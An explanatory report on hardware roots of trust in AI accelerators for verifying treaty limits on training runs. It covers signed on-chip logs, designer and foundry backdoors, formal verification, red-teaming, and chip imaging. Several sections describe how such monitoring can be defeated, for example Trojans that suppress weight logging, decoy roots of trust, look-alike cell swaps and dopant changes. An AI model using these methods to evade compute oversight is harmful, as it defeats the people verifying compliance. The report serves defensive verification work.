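# Hardware Roots of Trust for AI Accelerators: From Chip Design to Enforced Monitoring Software

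## The links between a chip's design and a trustworthy monitoring report

A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip, typically some fixed start-up code and a secret key, that the rest of the system depends on to work correctly. Phones and servers have had them for years. Researchers in AI governance want to use them in AI accelerators, the data-centre chips designed to train and run neural networks, so that one party can check what another has trained. The accelerator would record its own activity, and outsiders would need to be able to trust that record even if the chip's owner wanted to falsify it.

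The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would forbid very large training runs. Under such a treaty, an inspectorate might receive a short signed file from one accelerator in a foreign data centre. The file contains the chip's serial number, the dates of one month and three long strings of characters, each computed from what the chip had in memory at a random moment. The owner has explained which training job produced each string, the explanations check out, and none of the jobs broke the treaty. Can the inspectorate conclude that the chip took part in no forbidden run?

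The three strings are hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string. The same data always produce the same string, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it. The inspectorate can therefore keep a model's hash without having the model, and the owner cannot later pass off a different model as the one in the log.

The chip computes the digital signature from the file and a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the information was true when it was signed. If code on the chip wrote a false log, the signature will still be valid.

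So the inspectorate has to ask about the code. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and in this example it also writes the log. Something else must have loaded the firmware, and something must have checked it first. This chain has to begin with a component that nothing earlier has checked, called the root of trust. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives two definitions that are slightly in tension. One describes highly reliable components that perform critical security functions. The other is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", which describes how people treat the component and would hold even if the component were unreliable.

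A wider term is the trusted computing base, which covers all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the guarantee in question. For the inspectorate's log, it includes the start-up circuits, the logging firmware, the storage that protects the key, and usually the ordinary processor that sends the accelerator its instructions. "Trusted" here means that a person must rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

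The log involves five parties. The inspectorate is the Verifier, which wants to know whether a rule on training is being kept. The data-centre operator is the Prover, which owns the chips and must show that it keeps the rule. The designer, such as NVIDIA, designs the circuits. The foundry fabricates the chip from the designer's layout, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does this for almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The firmware signer holds the signing key that determines which firmware the chips will accept. Today the firmware signer and the designer are normally the same company, which causes much of the difficulty.

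### Where the question comes from

The idea of using AI hardware to verify claims is a few years older than the idea of using it to police training. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) described remote attestation, in which a root of trust signs a measurement of a system, such as which software version is running, so that a distant party can check it. The paper found that secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that protect code and data from the rest of the machine, existed only on general-purpose hardware. Researchers had run machine learning inside them on CPUs and GPUs, but not on chips built specifically for machine learning. Every new accelerator design would need its own investment in security, and the cost per chip could be high because product generations were short and batches were small. The paper still recommended that industry and academia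 develop security features for accelerators, mainly out of concern about the theft of data and models. It separately recommended that AI laboratories account precisely for the computing power a project uses.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part system that combines secure hardware with a way to account for training runs. On the chip, firmware interrupts the work at random moments and logs a hash of the neural network's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At the data centre, the Prover keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate results, and must produce the transcript that accounts for each logged hash. The two sides test the transcript on a small, isolated cluster that both trust, so the Verifier never sees the raw data. In the supply chain, a consortium of governments tracks each chip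 from the foundry to its buyer and keeps a directory of owners, and inspectors examine a random sample of the listed chips. Shavit describes the result as a chain of guarantees. Anyone planning a large forbidden run must use chips that the Verifier knows about, and those chips log the weights they hold. Inspecting a sample of chips exposes a Prover that hides the logs, and testing exposes a forged transcript, while a genuine transcript proves that the Prover carried out a forbidden run.

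The proposal assumes that the Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that may gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. It also relies on the chipmaker, which Shavit writes would have to sign only firmware that does the required logging. Shavit acknowledges in a footnote that more problems arise if the Verifier suspects the chipmaker and the Prover of colluding on backdoored firmware, and full protection against supply-chain attacks is outside the paper's scope. Shavit does ask designers to make their security features legible to Verifiers who do not trust them, and suggests open-source roots of trust as a useful step, but leaves open how much they would help.

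NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have since built or announced some version of Confidential Computing, which encrypts and isolates a workload on the chip and checks start-up firmware, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They nevertheless judge that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough for states to rely on against each other. Treaty designers have been cautious too. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found on-chip verification in four and on-site inspectors in seven. Some researchers would rather not rely on the chip's reports at all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketches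 a system that needs no chip trusted by both sides.

### Seven premises

A valid signature on a log shows that the Prover did no forbidden training only if seven further premises are all true. Different people can make different premises false.

1. The design has no hidden function. A designer, or a supplier whose ready-made circuit block the designer bought in, could add a circuit that switches logging off when a particular pattern of data arrives. A chip that follows such a design perfectly would still produce a false record.

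2. The silicon matches the design. Somebody at the foundry could alter the circuits, or a packaging plant could put a different piece of silicon in the package. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the attacks open to an adversary from design through manufacturing, along with the known countermeasures, and concluded that no single technique protects sufficiently. Nobody can patch a malicious circuit after the chip has shipped, either.

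3. The device key is unique and secret. This is the key with which the chip signs its logs. Anyone with a copy can write a spotless log on a laptop and sign it in the chip's name. If two chips share a key, the Prover can let one of them do innocent work and present its log as the other's.

4. Only signed firmware runs. The check at start-up has to work every time, and the Prover must have no way of switching it off. Chips often do come with an option to disable it, as Baker and colleagues point out. Old firmware is a problem as well. If the designer once signed a version with no logging in it, that signature stays valid until something on the chip refuses to go back to earlier versions.

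5. The firmware does what its signer claims, and it ran throughout. A signature identifies who approved the code and leaves open whether the code is any good. Timing matters too, because a Prover could run its chips for months on older firmware and install the logging version shortly before an inspection, a trick that Shavit anticipated.

6. The firmware sees the real workload. Perfectly honest logging code can record the wrong thing, for instance if the Prover keeps the model's weights in a region of memory that the code does not read. Accelerators also run jobs such as climate simulations, and Shavit found no straightforward way of telling these apart from training.

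7. No chip is missing or altered. The Prover has the chips in its own building, and hardware security specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access lets an attacker defeat a chip's protections. Chips that nobody has listed are worse still, since they send no log at all.

The last premise depends on much more than the chip, and it is far from true today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming companies, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown holders. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips therefore have no known owner. The facilities that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the total, so even most chips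 with a known owner had not been traced to a building. Epoch AI was looking for large and visible sites, so a determined search would find more. Still, a Verifier starting today could have flawless logs from every registered chip and know nothing about many others.

### How doubts add up

Suppose a Verifier has looked into all seven premises and is 95% confident of each. If the doubts are independent of one another, the probability that all seven hold is

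0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

Each of the seven links is fairly reliable, but there is a 30% chance that at least one fails. To be 95% confident in the whole chain, the Verifier would need to be about 99.3% confident in each link. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) know this effect well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that in large arguments, small doubts about individual steps can add up to significant doubt about the conclusion.

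The 95% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such a figure for any of these premises. The same paper cites interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The multiplication is more useful for comparing arguments, or for deciding which doubt to work on next, than for estimating how likely cheating is.

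The calculation also assumes that the premises are independent, which is its weakest part. A single dishonest designer could break four of them at once by putting a backdoor in the circuits, keeping copies of the device keys, leaving a flaw in the start-up check and signing firmware that omits the forbidden runs. Without independence, if each premise has a 95% probability of holding, the Verifier can conclude only that the probability of all seven holding is between 65%, if no two failures ever coincide, and 95%, if all the failures always coincide.

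Shared causes can therefore make the total look better. Suppose the designer's honesty is the only thing in doubt for those four premises, so they are either all true or all false. At 95% for the designer and 95% for each of the other three premises, the chain holds with a probability of about 81%, compared with 70% before. But if the Verifier is a state that gives the designer only an even chance of being honest, the probability drops to about 43%, and work on custody, inspections or the foundry cannot raise it above 50%. Comparing a chip's firmware with the designer's published hash would not help either, because a dishonest designer would have produced both.

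How much doubt to put on the designer depends on who is checking whom. Three cases cover most of the situations that matter.

### Three cases of distrust

In case A, a regulator trusts the designer but not the owner. For example, an American agency might require an American cloud company to report its training runs from NVIDIA chips. The agency has little reason to think that NVIDIA would rig its products for a customer's benefit, and it can punish a customer that cheats. Shavit calls this domestic oversight and likens it to the records that financial firms must keep for their regulators. The regulator can accept several premises on the designer's word, though the designer can still make mistakes and the owner still has physical access to the chips. Lighter tools may be enough here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests repurposing existing counters to count a chip's operations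 where domestic providers cooperate, and reserves a separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure for international verification. Google is an exception when it trains on its own accelerators, the TPUs, because it is both the designer and the owner.

In case B, a state checks a rival that uses chips designed by the rival's own industry. The United States might want to verify Chinese data centres that run on Huawei chips, or China might want to verify American ones that run on NVIDIA's. The rival's government can put pressure on the designer, and perhaps on the foundry and the data-centre operator as well. Baker and colleagues plan for a coordinated government effort in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the Verifier. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said these scenarios differ from the threats they usually consider.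 Hardware security researchers often assume an untrustworthy manufacturer, and less often an untrustworthy designer, because in ordinary commerce the designer wants the chip to be sound. In case B the Verifier cannot assume this, so it cannot investigate a suspicious log in the usual way, by asking the designer whether the firmware is genuine.

In case C, a state's own installations run chips designed in a rival country. Shavit's paper describes a version in which the United States and China might agree on permitted uses for the advanced chips that American export controls keep out of China, and then verify that Chinese companies stick to those uses. An American Verifier might accept the designer's assurances. The Chinese side would have reason to worry that a failure of the same seven premises could harm it as the monitored party. A hidden function might leak its models abroad, and a copied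 device key would let someone in the rival country forge a log of a forbidden run that never took place.

The designer might also be able to switch the chips off. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill-switches. The 2025 draft treaty lists remote deactivation as a possible mechanism for when the treaty's executive council cannot verify compliance. Baker and colleagues warn that controls built into a chip to enforce compliance could be used adversarially, and mention approval by several parties as one safeguard.

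The state in case C has one advantage over the Verifier in case B because it owns the chips and can cut open as many as it is willing to lose. A Verifier inspecting a rival's data centre can examine only the chips the rival allows.

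## Checking that a chip design hides no backdoor

Cutting a chip open can show at most that it matches its design, so the Verifier also has to look for backdoors in the design files. Some of those files are much easier to read than others.

### From description to layout

Engineers write the design of a modern chip in a hardware description language such as SystemVerilog, which resembles a programming language but describes circuits that all work at the same time. Most of this code is at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies the values the chip stores and how each changes from one clock tick to the next. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs then place the gates on the surface of the chip and route the wires, producing the layout, the geometric pattern that the foundry fabricates.

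Each translation makes the design harder to read. RTL has named signals and comments, while the netlist of a large chip can run to billions of gates. Synthesis also rearranges the logic to make the circuit smaller and faster. This rearrangement often conceals hardware Trojans (deliberate hidden changes to a chip's circuits) that somebody wrote into the RTL, according to *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026).

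A Trojan can come from the designer's own engineers, from a bought-in circuit block, or from another company's software for generating and translating circuits. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* that even encryption blocks come from outside suppliers. Corrupt design software is especially hard to catch because it could add gates to the netlist that have no counterpart in the RTL, so reviewing every line of the RTL would not reveal them.

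Most Trojans have a trigger and a payload. The trigger keeps the Trojan dormant until some condition is met, such as the chip receiving a long sequence of ordinary inputs or a counter reaching some number after the chip restarts. The payload is the harmful action. In a chip that logs training, it could be as small as suppressing the interrupt that makes the firmware record the weights.

### Mistakes that work like backdoors

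A reviewer who finds a flaw in a chip design often cannot tell whether it was deliberate. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust that Google and its partners built, contains a small processor called Ibex. Microsoft maintains CHERIoT-Ibex, an open variant with stronger memory protection. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) checked this variant mathematically against its specification and found around 30 bugs. The whole protection scheme depends on the rule that a program may narrow its own rights to memory but never widen them, and four of the bugs broke that rule. They also found one bug in plain Ibex, in the check on where the processor may fetch instructions from.

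These look like ordinary engineering mistakes, and most were in the newest part of the design. But anyone who had known about one of those four could have tried to use it to get around the memory protection, just as with a planted backdoor. An engineer who wanted to sabotage a logging chip would have good reason to write a similar flaw, since it may take only a line or two of code and can be explained as a mistake. A designer could also find an accidental flaw and keep quiet about it, and would then have a backdoor.

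If a flaw lets the Prover skip a log, the designer has to fix it, regardless of who caused it or why. The motive matters more when the Verifier judges the rest of the design. One honest mistake is little evidence about the other blocks, whereas a proven backdoor would be a reason to reject all of the designer's chips.

### Getting the files and testing them

The Verifier can do very little until the designer discloses something. Baker and colleagues set out four steps for securing any layer of the system: disclose the design, confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, test it for vulnerabilities, and fix or work around them. The designer can publish the design or show it only to the Verifier's engineers under supervision. Baker and colleagues also mention confidentiality-preserving disclosure, in which a secure computer might examine the secret design and release only the verdict.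 As they acknowledge, this works only if the Verifier already has other reasons to trust that computer, and the lack of a trusted computer is the original problem.

Publishing a chip design lets people whom neither side employs check it too. Ploix's team, from Oxford and Cambridge, could examine CHERIoT-Ibex because Microsoft had published it. Attackers, including a Prover looking for a flaw to keep secret, can read the same files.

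With the files in hand, the usual way to check a design is to simulate it on many inputs and compare the results with what it should do. This finds a great many mistakes but is a poor way to find Trojans. Suppose a Trojan wakes when one particular 64-bit number appears. There are

2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

such numbers, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to get through them all. If the trigger is two particular numbers in a row, the number of possibilities is squared.

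Researchers have tried to find backdoors by looking for circuits that never seem to do anything during tests. One method, Unused Circuit Identification, flags the parts of a design that have no effect on its outputs while the tests run. Other researchers then showed how to build a Trojan that evades this method because the tests exercise its logic without ever meeting its trigger condition. Duque Antón and colleagues report that two later detectors also missed Trojans with more complex triggers.

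Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 tests run on OpenTitan every night, with functional and code coverage above 90%. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests exercise. These figures are good by industry standards, but a Trojan of the kind just described could sit inside the covered code.

Another approach is to scan the netlist for structural patterns characteristic of Trojans. Nader Tehrani and colleagues built a scanner called LoRD that does this without training data. It scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the Trojan-infected designs from a 2025 contest at ICCAD, a conference on chip-design software. However, the contest's Trojans came before LoRD, so nobody had built them to evade it. A state-backed designer could run the same scanner on its own Trojan and keep changing the circuit until the scanner no longer flagged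 it.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a design has a stated property for every possible input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. If the proof fails, the program may produce a counterexample. The result can be very strong, but it depends on the property and assumptions chosen.

Researchers proved that the CHERIoT-Ibex processor's exchanges with memory always match those in its official specification, provided that both start in the same state. The specification is written in Sail, a language for describing exactly what each processor instruction does. They also proved that the processor never gets stuck, assuming memory responds within a limited number of clock cycles. They used a commercial checking program and a prototype translator that converted the Sail text into a form the program could read, so an error in either would weaken the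 result.

Ploix and colleagues write that no formal verification should claim to establish a deployed processor's correctness in an absolute sense. Their property concerns only what passes between the processor and memory, so it could hold even if a circuit leaked a secret key through tiny changes in power consumption. A proof also shows only that the processor follows its specification, so it doesn't rule out harmful behavior that the specification allows.

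Duque Antón and colleagues found a way to search for Trojans without any specification. Their method compares two copies of the same block. Both copies get the same input, but the checker may start each in any internal state it likes, including one in which the trigger sequence has already finished and one in which it has not begun. If the block is clean, the two copies should still agree. Write Fₖ for the stored values and outputs that an input first affects after k clock cycles. The checker then has to prove that

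if input₁(t) = input₂(t), then Fₖ,₁(t + k) = Fₖ,₂(t + k) for every k from 1 to n,

where 1 and 2 are the two copies and n is the last cycle at which an input reaches anything new. If the proof fails, the counterexample shows where the copies disagree, and an engineer inspects that spot. A separate check lists any signals that no input ever reaches, since a Trojan on a timer could hide there.

The method works mainly because the checker can choose the starting states. Even if a trigger takes a million steps, the checker can start one copy as if those steps had already happened. The method found every Trojan of this kind in the accelerators on Trust-Hub, a public collection of infected test designs.

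The method's guarantee covers only "non-interfering" blocks, whose result for one input does not depend on earlier or later inputs. An encryption block can meet this condition. A root of trust mostly does not, because it has to store information such as which firmware it has measured. A whole GPU does not either, because it keeps a model's weights in memory from one step to the next. The method also misses a Trojan triggered by a single input value, since that value would trigger it in both copies at once. For such Trojans, the paper relies on other techniques, which it describes as effective.

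Baker and colleagues describe formal verification as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware. Formally verifying CHERIoT-Ibex took a research team considerable effort, even though the processor has a three-stage pipeline and no branch predictor, virtual memory or built-in cache. A Verifier can reasonably ask for proofs about a small security processor, but equally complete proofs for a whole data-centre GPU seem a long way off.

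### Attacking the chip and repeating the translation

In red teaming, skilled attackers try to break the finished product. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, red-teamed OpenTitan before it was deployed in Chromebooks and servers. The institute's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes etching and milling away the packaging, measuring the signals that leak from a working chip, and firing lasers at the chip to cause errors. The work led to several hardening measures, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*.

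The laboratory tested whether somebody holding the chip could extract its keys or disturb its control logic, not whether the designers had hidden something in it. It worked with Google, lowRISC (the non-profit that looks after OpenTitan) and Nuvoton, which manufactures the chip. Working with these organisations makes sense for improving a product, but a Verifier facing a rival's chips would want its own attackers. The test tools are open source, though, so another team could repeat the measurements.

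Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that hardware companies seldom ask leading laboratories to stress-test their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and NVIDIA said it had no programme for paying outsiders who find flaws. Baker and colleagues would like an international competition or red teaming by intelligence agencies.

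None of these methods deals with corrupt design software unless the reviewers also examine the netlist and the layout. The Verifier could use a different supplier's checker to prove that the designer's netlist does what the reviewed RTL describes. This may be better than running the design tools again on the reviewed RTL and comparing the output with the designer's layout. The tools use random variation to run efficiently, so their output can differ between runs, and a mismatch would not show that anybody had cheated. Rerunning them also takes a lot of computing. Baker and colleagues quote a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. And if the Verifier runs the same corrupt program as the designer did, the output may contain the same Trojan.

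### How open OpenTitan is

OpenTitan is the best available test of how open a commercial security chip can be. Anyone can read, simulate and modify its RTL under a permissive licence. The project describes itself as the first open-source silicon root of trust. Google's announcement of the start of production, *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), calls the design "fully transparent".

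OpenTitan's *How we work* acknowledges that some code tied to design tools, foundry processes and proprietary technology cannot be open source, and that some test results may be confidential. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* warns that anyone building a chip from the design will also need analog circuits, foundry-supplied blocks such as memory, and vendor software, which are typically commercial or closed.

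These closed parts can include the memory that holds a root of trust's permanent secrets. This memory is one-time programmable, so writes to it cannot be reversed. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* describes an open controller on top of a proprietary block that stores the data. The project publishes a generic model of this block so that outsiders can simulate the chip, but their simulations do not include the real block that holds the keys.

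An analog companion block supplies the clocks, the main reset, the internal power and the raw random numbers. It also contains sensors that detect physical attacks, and OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* leaves most of the settings for its countermeasures under Nuvoton's control. The random numbers deserve particular suspicion because, if the block's maker could predict them, keys that depended on them might be guessable even if the numbers passed every statistical test for randomness.

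The published RTL also differs slightly from what the foundry receives. The company making the chip has to regenerate the random constants in the RTL before production, according to *Hardware Interfaces*, a page of OpenTitan's documentation. A Verifier who ran the design tools on the public files would get a somewhat different chip, and would need to ask the company for the real constants. The company might refuse, because one of them helps scramble the secrets in the one-time programmable memory.

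Nuvoton's chip has been shipping in Chromebooks since March 2026. The first models were the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*. That month, Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later in the year. The chip company Rivos has announced that its server chips use Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan for building into a larger chip. lowRISC notes that none of these parts is sold on the open market, and it names no AI accelerator that uses them. But Google says engineers are adapting OpenTitan circuits for Caliptra, a root of trust meant for large data-centre chips.

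### AI-assisted review of an open accelerator

Reading a chip design is slow, and language models may be able to do part of the work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers use AI to decide what in a design needs protecting, identify possible attacks, write tests and formal properties, and suggest repairs. The paper then describes a trial of an automated version of this process on part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator with a design published by NVIDIA that is much simpler than a data-centre GPU.

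The module chosen for the test receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and passes them to the right unit. Each 50-bit request has 16 bits for the address, 32 for the data and 2 for control, but none to identify the sender. The AI system identified this as a possible weakness and wrote tests that sent 31 requests to the module in simulation. The module passed 30 of them to working units without checking the sender's privileges, and the test program flagged all 30 as violations. The module also accepted the remaining request, but its address belonged to no unit and it went to an internal dummy.

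The 30 violations all come from one missing check, so they count as a single finding. Its absence may not be a fault, because the designers of a larger chip might have put the check upstream, where it would stop untrusted requests from reaching the module. Hasan and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the module itself, and they insist that people confirm AI output with simulation and formal reasoning.

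The system was also looking for a weakness from a standard catalogue. The case study gives no evidence about whether it would find a Trojan that a skilled engineer had tried to conceal. A Verifier with a large disclosed design could still use such tools for a quick first pass, which might catch many honest mistakes. Baker's team also hopes that AI will reduce the cost of formal proofs. Proofs would be more useful here because the Verifier can check them without trusting the AI that wrote them.

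### The decoy objection

Baker and colleagues argue in a footnote that an open root of trust would not remove the need to trust the designer. The Verifier would still need to confirm that the root of trust is properly integrated into the rest of the chip and is not, for example, a decoy.

An accelerator can contain a complete and faithful copy of Darjeeling and still run whatever the Prover likes. When the chip starts, Darjeeling checks the firmware's signature and sends a signal to approve or refuse it, but the designer could leave the refusal signal unconnected. In a subtler version, the signal works, but another processor on the chip can overwrite the approved firmware a moment later. In both cases, the published code is correct, any proofs about the block hold, and a laboratory that attacks the block will find it strong, because the backdoor is elsewhere on the chip.

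To rule this out, the Verifier would have to see how the root of trust controls the main processor's reset, which other circuits can write to the firmware's memory after the check, what the debug and test ports can reach, and where any other processors on the chip get their firmware. For training logs, it would also need part of the memory system's design, because the logging firmware must be able to read the regions that hold the weights. The NVDLA module had the same problem on a small scale, since nobody could tell from the module alone whether its missing check mattered.

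An open root of trust lets the Verifier check the internal design of only one important block, except for its closed components. The Verifier must still rely on the designer's account of how the rest of the chip interacts with that block, unless the designer discloses those details too.

### What disclosure would cost

Chip designers have good reasons to refuse to disclose their designs. A chip's memory system and internal connections help make it fast, and a Verifier that is a rival state probably has chip companies of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm designers less than it first appears to. Customers might have more confidence in the product, AI tools might find flaws in the disclosed code, and thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips. The argument from theft is weaker than it looks, because stolen files go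 out of date, while a verification agreement might require the designer to hand over every new generation.

A more promising approach is to disclose only the parts of the design that matter for security. Baker and colleagues suggest checking at least the hardware security module, a region of the chip used only for security. Such a module can be small, may change little between generations, and would reveal little to a competitor about how the chip multiplies matrices so quickly. The security experts they interviewed often favoured having one. But they found that leading AI chips lack such a module, and that NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a more general processor instead. This makes it harder to separate the security-relevant part of existing chips from the rest.

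Even with a separate module, the decoy objection applies to whatever stays secret. The designer could disclose the module, every wire that crosses its edge, and the circuits around the reset and the firmware's memory, while keeping the arithmetic units secret. A secret arithmetic unit can do little harm to the firmware if it cannot write to the firmware's memory. The Verifier would still have to confirm that no wires make this possible, either by examining the complete netlist under supervision or by inspecting the finished chip.

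## Checking that the fabricated chip matches its design

Even if the Verifier has reviewed a chip's complete layout and found nothing wrong, somebody could insert a hardware Trojan while the foundry turns that layout into silicon. Testing the finished chip has the same weakness as simulating the design, because a Trojan with a rare trigger stays dormant. The Verifier therefore has to inspect the physical circuits. Nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice when Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) wrote *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, and the experiments below all use changes that researchers made themselves.

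### Where a change can enter

A foundry prints a chip layer by layer. For each layer, it makes a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and projects the pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer until copies cover it. It then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging plant mounts each die in a housing with electrical contacts and, for an AI accelerator, puts memory in the same housing.

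If somebody alters a mask, or the layout file used to make it, every chip printed with that mask has the change. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single employee with access to the files could swap a few logic gates, and normal production would carry the swap through to the finished chips. An outsider who intercepted the file on its way to the foundry could do the same.

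Altering only some of the chips takes more work. The foundry could make a second set of masks for a few wafers, or treat those wafers differently at one step. The packaging plant could also mount a different die and print the usual label on the housing. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes opening several microSD cards to find out why a batch had failed. The chips inside varied greatly, although the cards were all labeled as the same Kingston product.

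A change in the masks is present in any chip the Verifier opens, but the Verifier can find a change to a few wafers only if it happens to open one of the altered chips.

### Taking a chip apart

*CRESS* (2026), a paper on assessing reverse-engineering attacks, describes the usual procedure. Technicians remove the die from its package with chemicals or machine tools. They cut a cross-section through a die to identify its materials and measure its dimensions, which they must know to strip it evenly. Then they etch and polish away one layer at a time, photographing each newly exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and can show individual transistors even in the latest chips.

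Software joins the pictures of each layer into one large image and tries to identify the features in it. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) lists these features, which include metal wires, transistor gates and vias, the small vertical connections between layers. Neural networks identify them better than older image-processing methods, but noise and uneven image quality still cause errors. In the last step, circuit extraction, software combines the layers, works out which logic gates the transistors form and how the wires connect them, and produces a netlist.

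Baker and colleagues divide the check into two comparisons. The first is between the chip and the layout that the designer claims to have sent to the foundry. A Verifier with the layout files can do this by laying the chip images over them. The second is between the layout and the netlist that the reviewers examined, to confirm that they match and that no analog circuits were added. Circuit extraction helps with this second comparison. Both build on methods the chip industry already uses to investigate failures and gather evidence for patent disputes.

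Every step can lose information. Uneven polishing can remove part of a layer before anyone photographs it. A speck of dust can hide a feature or look like one, and if the software misses a via, the netlist will be wrong.

### Finding planted changes in four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative public test of this kind of inspection. It used four real chips, made with the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) manufacturing processes. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller features.

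Designers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, which are ready-made patterns for single gates and other small functions, and fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. A red team simulated tampering by altering the design files instead of manufacturing tampered chips, so the genuine chips differed from the altered files just as tampered chips would differ from unaltered ones. For each chip, the team made ten changes to the files at random positions, replacing filler with a logic cell in four places and one logic cell with another in six.

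The blue team received the chips and the altered files and had to find the differences. The cells are at the bottom of a chip, under the wiring, so the team milled away the package, etched off the silicon and photographed the cells from the back. This avoided removing the metal layers one by one. Software then divided the image into individual cells. Where the file showed filler, the software checked for vias, which would indicate a logic cell. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of its type.

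| Process | Cells in the chip | Added cells found | False alarms for added cells | Replaced cells found | False alarms for replaced cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It found every added cell, and all three misses were replaced cells in the newest chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by eye. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the software took another two to five.

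Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a method that compares only the positions of the vias. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. It raised 30 false alarms on the 90 nm chip, 16 on the 40 nm chip and 91 on the 28 nm chip, but more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, because bright flaws in those images looked like vias.

### Changes that imaging may miss

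The red team chose its cells at random, whereas a real attacker would choose two cells that look alike but do different things. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such pairs in all four chips. To remove noise, they averaged images of up to 50 examples of each cell type. They then scored each pair of types by the share of their vias that matched. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12/16 = 0.75.

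Most pairs were easy to tell apart, with average similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 in the 28 nm process. But the 90 nm and 40 nm chips each had one pair with a perfect score of 1, and the 28 nm chip had five. The closest pair in the 65 nm chip scored 0.97. Most of these look-alikes are a gate and its logical opposite, so swapping them inverts the gate's output without changing the wiring.

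Sharper images of the same kind would not tell apart a pair whose vias are in identical places. To show that this matters, the researchers made a few such swaps in a layout of Ibex, the small processor inside OpenTitan. They never manufactured the altered processor, but in simulation it treated every program as fully privileged. Such a processor could let software bypass the start-up checks on firmware.

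Before fabrication, the designer can remedy this by leaving both members of each look-alike pair out of the chip. The foundry could still put one of those cells in place of another cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A Verifier with the layout files could confirm that they contain none of the excluded cells. The foundry often supplies the cell library, though, so the Verifier would also want to compare the cells for itself.

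Another kind of Trojan changes the dopants in a chip without changing the shapes of its cells and wires. Dopants are the small amounts of other elements that the foundry adds to silicon to make transistors work. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the type of dopant in a few existing transistors can sabotage a circuit. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, they tried this on the design of a random number generator from an Intel processor and claimed that the Trojan would resist detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

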